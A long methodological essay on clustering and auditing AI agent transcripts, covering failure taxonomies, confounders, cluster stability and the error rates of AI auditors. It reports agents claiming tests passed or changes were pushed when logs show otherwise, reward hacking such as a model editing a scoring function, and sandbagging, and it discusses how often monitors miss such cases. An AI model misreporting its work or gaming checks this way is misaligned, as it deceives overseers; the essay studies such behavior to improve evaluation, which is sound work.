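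A fixed vocabulary can also miss what is specific to a system. For instance, *MAST*'s 14 modes don't include choosing the wrong algorithm for a programming problem. When Cemri and colleagues induced taxonomies for six domains, the average overlap between two of them was 0.14 (shared codes divided by distinct codes across the two). Two lists of 15 codes with this overlap would share three or four. They argue that if a fixed checklist were enough, the method would keep producing the same list.

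That argument needs a baseline, because a model may give different names to the same failure. Comparing two taxonomies induced separately from the same system would show how much of the difference is due to wording. Grouping the codes into broader families raised the overlap to 0.50.

Hand-labeled failures also suggest that failure types differ between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sorts failures from three agent systems into seven types, of which only two occur in more than one system and none occurs in all three. However, the reported percentages are consistent with samples of just 29, 19 and 39 failures, and some types could hardly occur in every system. For example, a system that never queries performance metrics can't fail by querying them incorrectly.

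A fixed list is still more practical for comparing studies. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems that adapt to their tasks, uses MAST's 14 modes, so readers can compare its results with earlier work on other systems. If it had derived its own categories from the data, readers would first have had to work out which ones corresponded to MAST's.

The two approaches overlap. AdaMAST fixes its three main headings and induces the codes below them, while Act-ONOMY keeps its upper levels fairly stable and lets users add finer categories. An evaluator can assign the same explanations to both kinds of taxonomy, using the fixed one to compare systems and the induced one to decide what to repair. This requires one more model call per explanation, which takes little compute compared with rereading the runs. But an explanation written to find the earliest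 error may leave out a later one that the fixed taxonomy covers, and the evaluator would then have to find it in the transcript.

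## When a cluster reflects a surface feature and not a cause

A cluster can mislead an evaluator even if its name fits and its members belong together. The runs may be grouped by the wrong feature, such as the software project, when the evaluator wanted to know how agents behave. Changing the summaries or embeddings can correct this. A cluster may also reflect a behavior that is more common in failed runs but doesn't make them fail. To find out whether a behavior causes failures, an evaluator has to compare similar runs or do an experiment.

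### Why clusters follow subject matter

Suppose an embedding has only two entries. The topic entry is +3 for runs on a web shop and −3 for runs on a calendar library. The behavior entry is +1 if the agent edited the tests and −1 if it fixed the code. All four combinations are equally common, and we run k-means with *k* = 2.

Splitting the runs by topic puts the centroids at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Each run then differs from its centroid only in the behavior entry, for a squared distance of 1. Splitting by behavior puts the centroids at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and gives each run a squared distance of 3² = 9, so the topic split has the lower k-means error. If the topic entry were ±0.5 and the agents did exactly the same things, the topic split would still give 1 per run, but the behavior split would give only 0.25 and have the lower error.

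K-means can find the behavior split even when the topic entry is ±3. If the starting centroids are two shop runs with different behaviors, each run joins the centroid that shares its behavior, and the procedure stops there. But an analyst who tries several starts and keeps the lowest total would discard this grouping.

Using *k* = 4 would separate all four combinations, but larger evaluations have too many combinations for this to work. With 100 tasks and five behaviors there are 500, so a collection of 1,000 runs would have an average of only two runs per combination. Real embeddings also spread each feature over many entries. K-means adds up the squared differences across entries, so nine entries that each shift by ±1 with the topic have as much influence as one entry that shifts by ±3.

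*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect topics to have so much influence. It studies embedding methods such as Word2Vec, which learn from the words that occur near each other, and assumes that documents follow a topic model, in which each document is a mix of topics. Under these assumptions, the average of a document's word embeddings depends only on its mix of topics, at least approximately, so clustering these averages groups documents with similar mixes. Averaging ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "edited the code, then ran the tests" from "ran the tests, then edited the code". Modern embedding models take word order into account, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

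The way text is represented affects which feature dominates the clusters. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, k-means on embeddings recovered topics but not languages. A topic model that only counts words scored 83 out of 100 on languages but 28 on topics, where random assignment would score about the same. Texts in French and German share few words, so language is the biggest difference between their word counts.

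To check what a clustering has followed, an analyst can compare it with known labels using the adjusted Rand index (ARI),

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{\text{maximum}-\text{expected}}$$

where "observed" is the number of pairs of runs that are together in both groupings, and "expected" is the number one would get by chance. The ARI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the six-run example from the first section, the first summary instruction produced clusters with an ARI of 1 with the project labels. With the behavior labels, two pairs are together in both groupings, compared with 2.4 expected and a maximum of 6, so the ARI is −0.11.

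*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) reports this measure for seven public datasets. K-means on two kinds of embeddings scored 0.42 and 0.49 at recovering the topics of newsgroup posts, but only 0.02 and 0.04 at recovering the emotions in Reddit comments, where the best method in the comparison scored 0.08. Emotion is difficult to recover for other reasons too, since there are 27 categories and more than a third of the comments have no emotion label.

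### Other surface features

Agents can do the same thing using tools with different names. For *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 64,380 runs on software tasks from 43 scaffolds. They needed 45 parsers to read the logs. They then mapped 97 tool-call patterns and 87 shell commands to six types of action, so a search counts as exploration whether the agent uses "grep" or a scaffold's own search tool. Clustering the raw logs could easily have grouped the runs by scaffold.

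Wording varies even within one scaffold. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) uses a language model to merge descriptions of equivalent steps before comparing runs of multi-agent systems. Otherwise, two wordings of the same step would count as different steps.

Run length can also determine the clusters, especially if an analyst represents each run by how many steps of each type it has. A run with 5 reads and 5 edits has the same mix of steps as one with 50 reads and 50 edits, but the Euclidean distance between them is about 64. The short run is only 10 away from a run with 5 reads and 15 edits, which has a different mix. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it compares proportions.

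Some text in a run reveals its outcome. *Divergent Paths* drops the final step from runs on a medical benchmark because that step contains the diagnosis the benchmark grades. With that step included, clusters could have separated successes from failures without showing anything about how the agents reached their answers.

The visible symptoms of a failure can also appear long after its cause. Of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, half contained the agent's decisive error by step 7, but it took until about step 16 for half to show any visible sign of it. Clustering runs by error message would therefore often group them by a late consequence rather than by cause. For example, two runs might both end with a missing-file error, one because the agent misread the task and the other because it installed the wrong package.

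### Narration and action

Agents describe their work as they go, and a model that summarizes runs may rely on those descriptions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares such descriptions with logs of what the agents did. Its collection has 5,851 coding sessions by real developers, mostly with Claude Code, and 355,942 tool calls. For each session, the paper looks for a stated plan, the log of tool calls, and the agent's final report.

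On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. This figure reflects the lengths of the sessions and reports more than the reports' honesty. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action, so such a report could cover no more than 7% of the actions. A language model reconstructing the types of actions from the report alone had an average F1 score of 0.20. Reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not the developer later changed the agent's code, so a sparse report isn't a useful sign of failure.

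The researchers also tested whether reports follow the plan when the agent's actions don't. They reduced all three records to sequences of action types, such as "read" and "write", and computed

$$\text{repair}=\frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)-\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

where *R* is the report, *P* the plan and *L* the log, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence found in both records in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and execute, but only reads and writes. If its report claims all three, the repair score is (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33. A positive score means that the report matches the plan better than the log.

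The repair score is positive when an agent's report matches its plan better than the log of its actions does. It was positive in 39% of sessions and rose as the actions diverged from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. However, part of this correlation is built into the measure. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan any better and the score can't be positive. The highest possible score rises as the agent departs from the plan, so some correlation would appear however agents wrote their reports. The paper's adjustment for the lengths of the records doesn't remove this effect.

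Their hand-checked examples are more convincing. In one, the agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files for text. In another, the agent claimed to have pushed changes to a remote server, but the log contained no such command. How often this happens is unknown. The language model that checked claims against the logs marked 35.3% as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from that figure because the model agreed poorly with human coding (a kappa of 0.185) and erred in the agents' favor.

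Even occasional false claims can put runs in the wrong clusters:

| Run | What the log shows | What the report claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent ran the tests and they passed | All tests pass |
| B | The agent searched the test files | All tests pass |
| C | The agent searched the test files | The tests could not be run |

Clustering summaries of the reports would group A with B. Clustering summaries of the logs would group B with C, which is more useful to someone looking for untested code. The problem also occurs outside final reports. For example, Taxi's text-pattern taxonomy sorts some steps by the agent's description of what it is doing.

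An evaluator can reduce the problem by giving the summarizing model only the tool calls and their results. But this removes the agent's stated reasons, which may be necessary to distinguish an honest mistake from cheating. It may be better to write one summary from the agent's messages and another from the log of tool calls, then read the runs where the two summaries disagree.

### When difficulty explains the failures

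A cluster that accurately captures a behavior can still give a false impression of its effect. Suppose that 100 runs in which the agent repeatedly reran the same command form a cluster. They fail 65% of the time, compared with 35% for 100 other runs. It would be natural to conclude that rerunning commands causes failures, but splitting the runs by task difficulty gives a different picture:

| Tasks | Runs in the cluster | Failed | Other runs | Failed |
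|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| Easy | 20 | 5 (25%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| All | 100 | 65 (65%) | 100 | 35 (35%) |

Among hard tasks, runs in the cluster fail exactly as often as other runs, and the same is true of easy tasks. The cluster has a higher overall failure rate only because agents rerun commands more often on hard tasks. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both the behavior and the outcome. A significance test wouldn't reveal this, because the gap is real. A 30-point gap between two groups of 100 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

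Something similar happened in research on run length. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark, and suggested that stopping some runs early could save computing power. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) then studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 software tasks. Every agent took longer when it failed, by 14% to 112%, but every agent also took more steps on harder tasks.

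Successful runs were shorter overall, but longer after controlling for task difficulty. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks, or 63%.

This doesn't show that longer runs are better, because the comparison within tasks has its own confounder. Each agent attempted each task once, so the successful and failed runs came from different agents. If strong agents tend to work for longer, successful runs will be longer even if the extra steps achieve nothing. To control for both the task and the agent, an evaluator needs repeated runs of each agent on each task. Even then, a run might be long because something went wrong early and the agent spent many steps trying to fix it.

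Mehtiyev and Assunção consider the structure of runs a better signal. Agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks (rank correlation 0.68), as did agents that spent more of their steps checking their work (0.50). But these correlations compare 19 agents with different models, and each agent followed much the same strategy on easy and hard tasks. A better model could be the cause of both the later first edit and the higher success rate. One agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no checking, so telling a weak agent to check more might not help it much.

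Agreement across many agents doesn't rule out confounding. Ma and colleagues found that shorter runs were associated with success in at least 88% of the model and scaffold combinations where they could measure a direction. They had about 500 runs per combination on a benchmark of 500 tasks, so they were mostly comparing runs on different tasks. If harder tasks lead to longer runs and more failures for every agent, nearly every agent will show the same misleading relationship.

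Other signals differ between agents. In the same study, a lower error rate went with success for 47 combinations and with failure for 48. Ma and colleagues suggest that errors are normal for an agent that constantly edits and tests, but a sign of trouble for one that explores at length. Noise would also produce an even split if error rates were unrelated to success, so these counts alone don't prove that the agents differ. Still, a cluster of runs with many errors may not mean the same thing for every scaffold.

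Failure rates are a more direct way to control for task difficulty than an embedding of the task description. They should preferably come from other agents' runs, so that a run's own failure doesn't make its task look harder. Freyaldenhoven shows that, under his assumptions, adding the embedding to a statistical model is equivalent to controlling for the topic mix, so it works only if the topic mix captures the confounding. That is doubtful for software tasks. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, 12 of the 55 tasks that no agent solved required changes of at most ten lines in one file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. The size of the change didn't distinguish these tasks from similar ones that every agent solved.

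### Four ways to reduce the problem

The most common remedy is to write summaries that leave out task details. In the two-entry example, this is like shrinking the topic entry from 3 to 0.5. In Hodoscope's tests, though, removing the summaries clearly slowed the search on only one of three benchmarks. Whoever writes the summary instructions also has to anticipate which details would interfere, because a summary that omits project names can still mention a tool that only one scaffold has.

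An analyst can instead state what the clusters should be about. *ClusterFusion* (2025) argues that a clustering task isn't fully specified until someone says which aspects of the data matter. Wang and colleagues' method takes a stated goal and selects from proposed cluster descriptions so that each text fits roughly one of them. Löwe and Silcock use one language model to coordinate others that propose, test and revise the categories. When they withheld the goal, the average adjusted Rand index (ARI) fell by only 0.05, but it fell more where several groupings were valid. This applies to agent runs, which an analyst might group by project, strategy or type of mistake.

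Having language models read the texts is expensive. At standard prices, Löwe and Silcock's method cost between $246 and $314 for about 82,000 mostly short texts, compared with 39 cents for the better of the two embedding methods. Telling the embedding model what to cluster by would be much cheaper, but it doesn't always work. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an embedding model designed to follow instructions did no better than random assignment when clustering by language or style. *CIM-Embed* trains directly for this ability, using pairs of objects that match under one instruction but not under another.

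#### Erasing a known confounder

If the analyst has labels for the unwanted feature, linear erasure can remove it from existing embeddings. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that changes the embeddings as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the feature. It finds the matrix *P* that solves

$$\min_P \mathbb{E}\|PX-X\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Cov}(PX,C)=0$$

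where *X* is the embedding and *C* the label. The constraint removes every linear relationship between the new embedding and the label. In the two-entry example, erasing the topic turns (±3, ±1) into (0, ±1), and k-means then splits the runs by behavior.

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether erasing information about a text's source from its embedding improves clustering. The texts were about US politics and came from different sources, such as newspapers and summaries of bills. Before erasure, k-means tended to group them by source. Erasure improved agreement with 21 policy topics for all ten embedding models. With the best model on bills and newspapers, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) rose from 0.17 to 0.33, a large improvement, but the clusters still matched the topics poorly.

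For agent runs, the main danger is that the feature to erase may be related to the behavior of interest. Suppose that in the two-entry example, 90% of shop runs edit the tests and 90% of calendar runs fix the code. Erasure now amounts to subtracting the average of each topic. This changes the behavior entry as follows:

| Runs | Share of all runs | Behavior entry before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
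| Shop, edited the tests | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Shop, fixed the code | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| Calendar, edited the tests | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Calendar, fixed the code | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

Most of the runs that edited the tests are now close to most of the runs that fixed the code. With *k* = 2, k-means gets its lowest total squared distance by separating one of the 5% groups from everything else. The runs in that group are unusual for their topic, which may be interesting, but the clusters no longer show which agents edited the tests.

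Erasure also needs enough examples of each label. It didn't help when Fan and colleagues tried to remove the effect of dozens of news sources, many with only a handful of articles. An evaluation with 100 tasks and 10 runs per task could have the same problem. Erasing the effect of a dozen projects or three scaffolds is more promising. Features that nobody has labeled remain in the embeddings.

#### Comparing runs of the same task

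*Divergent Paths* clusters each task separately to see where successful and failed runs diverge. This removes differences in difficulty as well as subject, but it makes behaviors hard to count across tasks. Another option is to cluster the whole collection but compare failure rates only within tasks, as in the table of hard and easy tasks.

Tasks that always have the same outcome provide no comparison between successful and failed runs. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, 84 of the 500 tasks had the same outcome for all 19 agents. With a single agent there would be more such tasks, so an analysis of why that agent fails could leave out the tasks it fails every time.

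### From a cluster to a cause

An evaluator who finds a cluster with a high failure rate should first check how much it overlaps with known metadata, such as the task, project, scaffold, model and number of steps. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures this overlap for a whole clustering. For a single cluster, the evaluator can just compare each project's or model's share of the cluster with its share of the collection. A large overlap is a reason for caution, but the cluster can still be useful. Hodoscope found the copied code on Commit0, for example, because one model copied code so often.

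The next step is to stratify by comparing runs inside and outside the cluster within groups that share the suspected confounder. Ideally, each group contains runs of one agent on one task. If these groups are too small, the evaluator can combine tasks with similar failure rates. A difference that disappears within the groups probably came from the confounder, while one that remains is more likely to reflect a cause, although an unmeasured factor could still explain it.

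The last step is to change the suspected cause and run the agent again. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates a related test. A language model explains each failure by naming the mistake, where it happened, what triggered it and a possible correction. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the surroundings. If an agent analyzed a spreadsheet but never saved the required report, a sibling task might require it to query a database and save the result to a file.

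ProbeAgent runs the same agent on at least three sibling tasks. If the mistake recurs in at least two thirds of them, ProbeAgent labels it agent behavior. If it never recurs, ProbeAgent labels it task-specific, and anything in between counts as weak evidence. ProbeAgent also checks that each sibling task has a working solution and that an agent that does nothing fails it, so that a broken task doesn't look like an agent's mistake.

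The labels depend heavily on the number of attempts, because a sibling counts if the mistake recurs in it even once. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 30% of attempts. With three attempts per sibling, the mistake would appear in 66% of siblings, and ProbeAgent would have a 73% chance of calling it agent behavior after three siblings. If the mistake occurred in only 10% of attempts, ProbeAgent would have a 39% chance of labeling it task-specific, even though it was equally likely in every task.

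Recurrence also doesn't prove that the suspected trigger caused the failure. The siblings all contain that trigger, so the test can't show whether the agent would make the same mistake without it. For example, an agent that forgets to save a report might also forget to send an email or close a ticket. In Huang and colleagues' study, human reviewers accepted 90.0% of the failure-mode descriptions that the system had assigned, which shows that the descriptions fit the failures but not that the triggers caused them.

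A direct test keeps the task the same and changes only the suspected cause. The InterCode repair came close, but it combined two changes. The effect of an instruction is even harder to isolate. For example, telling an agent to stop rerunning commands might also make it give up sooner.

Such a test may need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 65% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 170 runs with the change and 170 without it. Using the same tasks in both conditions keeps difficulty from confounding the result and can reduce the number of runs needed.

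## How far cluster counts and search results can be trusted

An evaluator who reports that 12% of failed runs belong to a certain cluster can be wrong, even without making any claim about causes. Repeating the analysis may produce different clusters, and even a stable cluster may contain many runs that don't fit its name. Counts from searches have other errors, which are worst for rare behavior.

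### Whether the same clusters come back

K-means starts from random centroids, so two attempts with different random seeds can end in different groupings. Changing the number of clusters can also regroup the runs instead of just splitting existing clusters. For example, suppose six runs have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With *k* = 2, the best grouping is {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. With *k* = 3, it is {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}, so the runs at 2 and 3, which were in different clusters, are now in the same one.

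The adjusted Rand index (ARI), which the previous section used to compare clusters with known labels, can also compare two clusterings with each other. The six runs form 15 pairs. The first grouping puts 6 pairs together, the second puts 3 together, and 2 pairs are together in both. By chance we would expect 6 × 3 / 15 = 1.2 shared pairs, and the formula takes the average of 6 and 3, or 4.5, as the maximum. This gives

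$$\text{ARI}=\frac{2-1.2}{4.5-1.2}\approx 0.24$$

which is low, even though both groupings look sensible.

A high ARI can also be misleading, because large clusters contain most of the pairs of runs. Suppose one clustering divides 1,000 runs into groups of 500, 490 and 10, and another merges the group of 10 into the group of 490. The ARI is 0.98, but the small cluster, which may be the one worth reading, has disappeared. An analyst who cares about a particular cluster should find its closest match in the other clustering and divide the number of runs the two clusters share by the number that are in at least one of them. For the group of 10, the result is 10/500, or 0.02.

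An analyst could test whether a cluster is stable by repeating the clustering with 20 seeds, leaving out a random tenth of the runs each time, and recording how often the cluster reappears. If a language model wrote the summaries, repeating only k-means is not enough, because the model might write different summaries the next time. The choice of embedding model also affects the clusters, because it determines which runs are close together. Two embedding models can score equally well against known topics and still group many individual runs differently.

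There is little published evidence on any of this for agent runs. ProbeLLM tested HDBSCAN settings on answers to single questions, and Hodoscope's repeated tests didn't measure whether the same steps were grouped together each time.

Even when clusters are stable, the largest one may not represent the most common problem. If a method splits poor testing into four clusters but leaves login errors in one, login errors may top the list although poor testing is more common. Stable clusters also aren't necessarily useful, since a method might group runs by software project instead of by problem with every random seed.

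### Whether the name fits the members

A language model that names a cluster usually sees only some of its members. Suppose a name fits 70% of a cluster. If the model saw three random members, as in *Semantic Feature Analysis*, there is a 34% chance that all three fit the name and the model saw none of the other 30%. Showing it 50 members, as Clio does, practically rules this out, but the model may still choose a name that fits only the majority.

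Existing checks of cluster names are limited. Anthropic's reviewers found that, on average, 3% of the members of a Clio cluster did not clearly belong in it, but those clusters mostly described what users had asked for, which is easier to judge than how an agent behaved. Moda's raters judged whether names were specific enough to act on, but a specific name can still be wrong and lead a developer to fix the wrong thing.

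A better check is to turn the cluster's name into a rule and have a reviewer apply it to runs from inside and outside the cluster, without knowing which are which. Suppose a cluster called "never ran the tests" contains 200 of 1,000 runs. The reviewer reads 50 of its members and 35 fit the rule, which suggests about 140 in the whole cluster. Of 100 runs from outside, 5 also fit, which suggests another 40 among the remaining 800. The estimated total is therefore 180. The cluster's size of 200 is close to this only because the 60 members that don't belong and the 40 missing runs partly cancel out.

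The estimate is still rough. With 5 matches in a sample of 100, the 95% interval for the number of matching runs outside the cluster is about 13 to 90. An evaluator who wants an accurate total may therefore have to read many more runs outside the cluster than inside it.

Category names can also influence the model that assigns runs to them. To test for this in Transect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for analyzing transcripts, Pilditch and colleagues provide instructions for a coding assistant to rename the categories while keeping their definitions fixed. If renaming "Hypothesising" to "Proposing explanations" changes many of the model's assignments, the model is relying on the name more than on the definition.

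### Testing a pattern on the runs that suggested it

Clusters always differ, because the method puts similar runs together. Suppose 100 runs differ in one number, such as the share of steps the agent spent on testing, and the numbers follow a single bell curve, so there are no separate kinds of run. K-means with *k* = 2 will still split the curve near the middle. The averages of the two halves will be about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and an ordinary *t*-test will give a p-value far below one in a billion. That p-value is invalid because the test assumes that the groups were chosen without looking at the numbers, and k-means used the numbers to choose them.

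*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) presents a test for this situation. The test applies to a method that starts with every point alone and repeatedly joins the closest groups. It calculates how often chance would produce such a large gap in data that lead to these same clusters, rather than between any two groups, so a gap that the clustering itself created no longer looks surprising.

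*Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends the idea to comparisons among several clusters, and *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) extends it to data whose pattern of variation isn't known in advance. These methods rely on a statistical model of how the data vary. An evaluator would have to justify that model for embeddings with thousands of entries, and for runs that are not independent because they share tasks.

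Evaluators more often compare clusters on something that wasn't used to form them, such as whether the run failed. The ordinary significance test is then valid for a comparison they chose beforehand, but not for one they picked because it stood out among many. Suppose there are 50 clusters of 20 runs each, and every run has a 40% chance of failing regardless of its cluster. Any given cluster has only a 2% chance of 13 or more failures, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of the 50 will have that many. An analyst who tests only that cluster will find a "significantly" high failure rate, even though the difference is due to chance.

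The simple remedy is to hold out half the runs. The analyst clusters the other half, picks a pattern, writes it down as a rule, and tests it once on the held-out runs. In the example above, the cluster's failure rate would fall back to about 40% there.

Holding out runs doesn't fix every problem:

- The tested quantity still can't be one that defines the groups. In the bell-curve example, if we assign 100 new runs to the nearest centroid, their averages will again be about 1.6 standard deviations apart.
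- A random split can put the same tasks in both halves. If a task's broken grader fails all ten attempts, the analyst may find a cluster of those failures in one half and "confirm" it in the other. Splitting by task avoids this.
- Rare behavior may not survive the split. If it occurs in five runs, there is a 19% chance that the held-out half will contain at most one of them.

If the analyst revises the rule after seeing the result on the held-out half, testing the revised rule requires new runs. If the model reading the runs makes the same mistake in both halves, the test won't detect it.

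### Behaviors that a sample misses

Reading a random sample avoids the problems of clustering but easily misses rare behavior. Suppose 5 of 10,000 runs contain an exploit and an evaluator reads 200. Each of the five has a 2% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1-(1-0.02)^5\approx 0.096$$

or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the evaluator would have to read about 4,500 runs.

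Finding nothing in 200 runs is therefore weak evidence, because at the usual 95% level there could still be up to about 150 cases among the 10,000. If the evaluator finds one case, scaling up gives an estimate of 50, ten times the true number of 5.

These calculations require a random sample, and MALT, METR's collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, is not one. As METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) explains, researchers found cases of reward hacking by looking at unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using models to classify transcripts. People then reviewed every case. The collection is a useful set of examples, but METR warns that the share of runs with a given label doesn't show how common the behavior is.

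### False alarms in a full search

A reader model can search every run, which solves the sampling problem but introduces false alarms. Suppose it catches 98% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of other runs. The value of its results depends heavily on how common the behavior is:

| Real cases in 10,000 runs | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged runs that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
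| 50 | 49 | about 498 | 9% |
| 500 | 490 | 475 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 1,960 | 400 | 83% |

If 50 of the 10,000 runs are real cases, the search flags 547 runs, and a person checking them reads about 11 for each real case. That may be acceptable, since the alternative is reading all 10,000. But an unchecked count would be about 11 times the true number. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for half of the flagged runs to be real.

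Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but usually miss more cases. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found this trade-off in most of the language-model monitors it tested.

#### A test of AI auditors

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) measured these error rates on MALT. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's earlier tests with two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In METR's tests a year earlier, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of true cases at the same false-positive rate.

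OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, apparently a report on the same study, puts recall for reward hacking at 98% and mentions 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With 98% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, that ratio would arise if about 3.3% of runs contained misbehavior, and it would be worse if misbehavior were rarer.

The 98% probably overstates how much reward hacking these models would catch elsewhere, mainly because METR could include only the hacks that someone had found. A hack with an ordinary score and no suspicious wording was less likely to enter the collection, and a reader model would probably miss it too. One hack that every auditor caught was blatant: OpenAI's o3 had edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. The sample is also small. MALT contains 103 natural examples, and if the test used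 all of them, 98% would mean 101 catches, with a 95% interval from about 93% to nearly 100%.

Researchers produced most of the examples behind the sandbagging result by telling a model to sabotage its work and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. METR says such examples are often obvious and may lack realism.

False-alarm rates depend on accurate labels too. People had checked only 1,014 of MALT's benign runs, and METR expects about 6% of the other 8,229 to have the wrong label. On those unchecked runs, even a perfect monitor would seem to raise false alarms about 6% of the time. METR therefore reported its monitors' results only on the checked runs.

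#### Estimating how common a behavior is

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors don't yet seem feasible where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is on average. The second conclusion holds for common behavior but is doubtful for rare behavior. If the error rates are known, an analyst can correct the count with

$$p=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

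where *q* is the share of runs flagged, *f* the false-alarm rate, *r* the recall, and *p* the estimated share of real cases. In the example with 50 real cases, *q* is 5.465%, and the formula correctly returns 0.5%.

Suppose the analyst still assumes a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the true rate in this collection is 5.5%. The reader model flags about 596 runs, and the corrected estimate is 104 cases, twice the real number. If the true rate is 4.5%, the estimate is slightly below zero. With 2,000 real cases, a true rate of 5.5% would raise the estimate only to about 2,040.

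Few evaluators can measure a false-alarm rate that precisely. Even on 1,014 benign runs, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, or 130 runs in 10,000. The rate may also change with the tasks and the agents. For rare behavior, it is safer to have people check the flagged runs, or a random sample of them, along with a sample of the unflagged runs.

#### Planted cases and missing verdicts

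Evaluators can measure recall by planting cases instead of collecting natural ones. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) inserted the correct answer into runs that its detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing the agent had read or executed produced the answer, and wrongly flagged 2 of 45 in which executed code had written it. This is a good result, but the false-alarm test was easy because the detector had already cleared those runs before the change. Planted cases also test a detector only on the kinds of cheating that someone thought to plant.

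In the same study, runs without a verdict could change the measured rate considerably. The detector flagged a Gemini model as having reached its answer without doing the work in 25.8% of all runs, or 36.2% of the runs that received a verdict. If every run without a verdict were also a case, the true rate would be 54.6%. These figures match 25 cases, 44 clean runs and 28 runs without a verdict. The lowest and highest rates are both unlikely, but according to the study the verdicts are probably not missing at random, so the analyst can't ignore the runs that lack one.

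Errors of this kind can change a model's benchmark score. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of AI models, began giving a score of zero in August 2026 to Terminal-Bench attempts it had flagged as reward hacking. If such a system wrongly flagged 5% of honest successes, a model that honestly solved 80% of the tasks would lose four percentage points. PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers, uses a more cautious process. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a judge searches the logs for forbidden web addresses and marks attempts that contain them for review before disqualification.

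*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cites a proposal to avoid auditing finished runs by building opportunities for cheating into the test environment, so that software can tell with certainty whether an agent used one. The resulting counts are reliable for the exploits that designers build in, but they leave out any the designers didn't anticipate.

### The analyst's choices

These error rates all come from one analysis, which could have been done differently. Three summary prompts, three reader models, two units of analysis and four values of *k* already allow 72 versions. If the analyst tries several and reports the one with the clearest result, readers can't tell how much of that clarity came from choosing among versions. The usual corrections for multiple tests don't help much, because nobody recorded how many versions the analyst tried or considered.

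The wording of a rubric can change how many runs it flags. The prompt in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, covers tampering with tests, deliberate underperformance and flattering the evaluator. The requested output is the probability that "the user would want you to flag" the run. A rubric that covered only tampering would probably flag fewer of the same runs, though neither count would be wrong by its own definition.

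Background information can have a similar effect. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) studied AI auditors that try to provoke reward hacking in another model. Giving the auditor transcripts raised the measured level of reward hacking, and giving it just the abstract of the ImpossibleBench paper produced most of that increase. In a follow-up test, including a codebase clearly lowered the measured level for three of four auditor-target pairs, while the effect of transcripts disappeared. Reader models that only read finished runs may react differently, but evaluators could test this by varying the background information in the prompt.

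#### How Transect records the choices

Pilditch and colleagues published Transect in October 2026 partly to make such choices visible. The analyst supplies categories and definitions in a file called a Spec, rather than having Transect discover clusters, and applies the same Spec to every run in a family of similar evaluations. A separate configuration specifies the reader models and how many times each one judges the same material.

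Transect numbers the agent's outputs in order. It then puts data taken directly from the record, such as token counts and sub-agent start times, on the same timeline as labels from reader models. A reviewer can trace any label back to the part of the transcript it describes. Transect also stores the prompts, definitions and individual answers, so another analyst can re-examine the results without new model calls.

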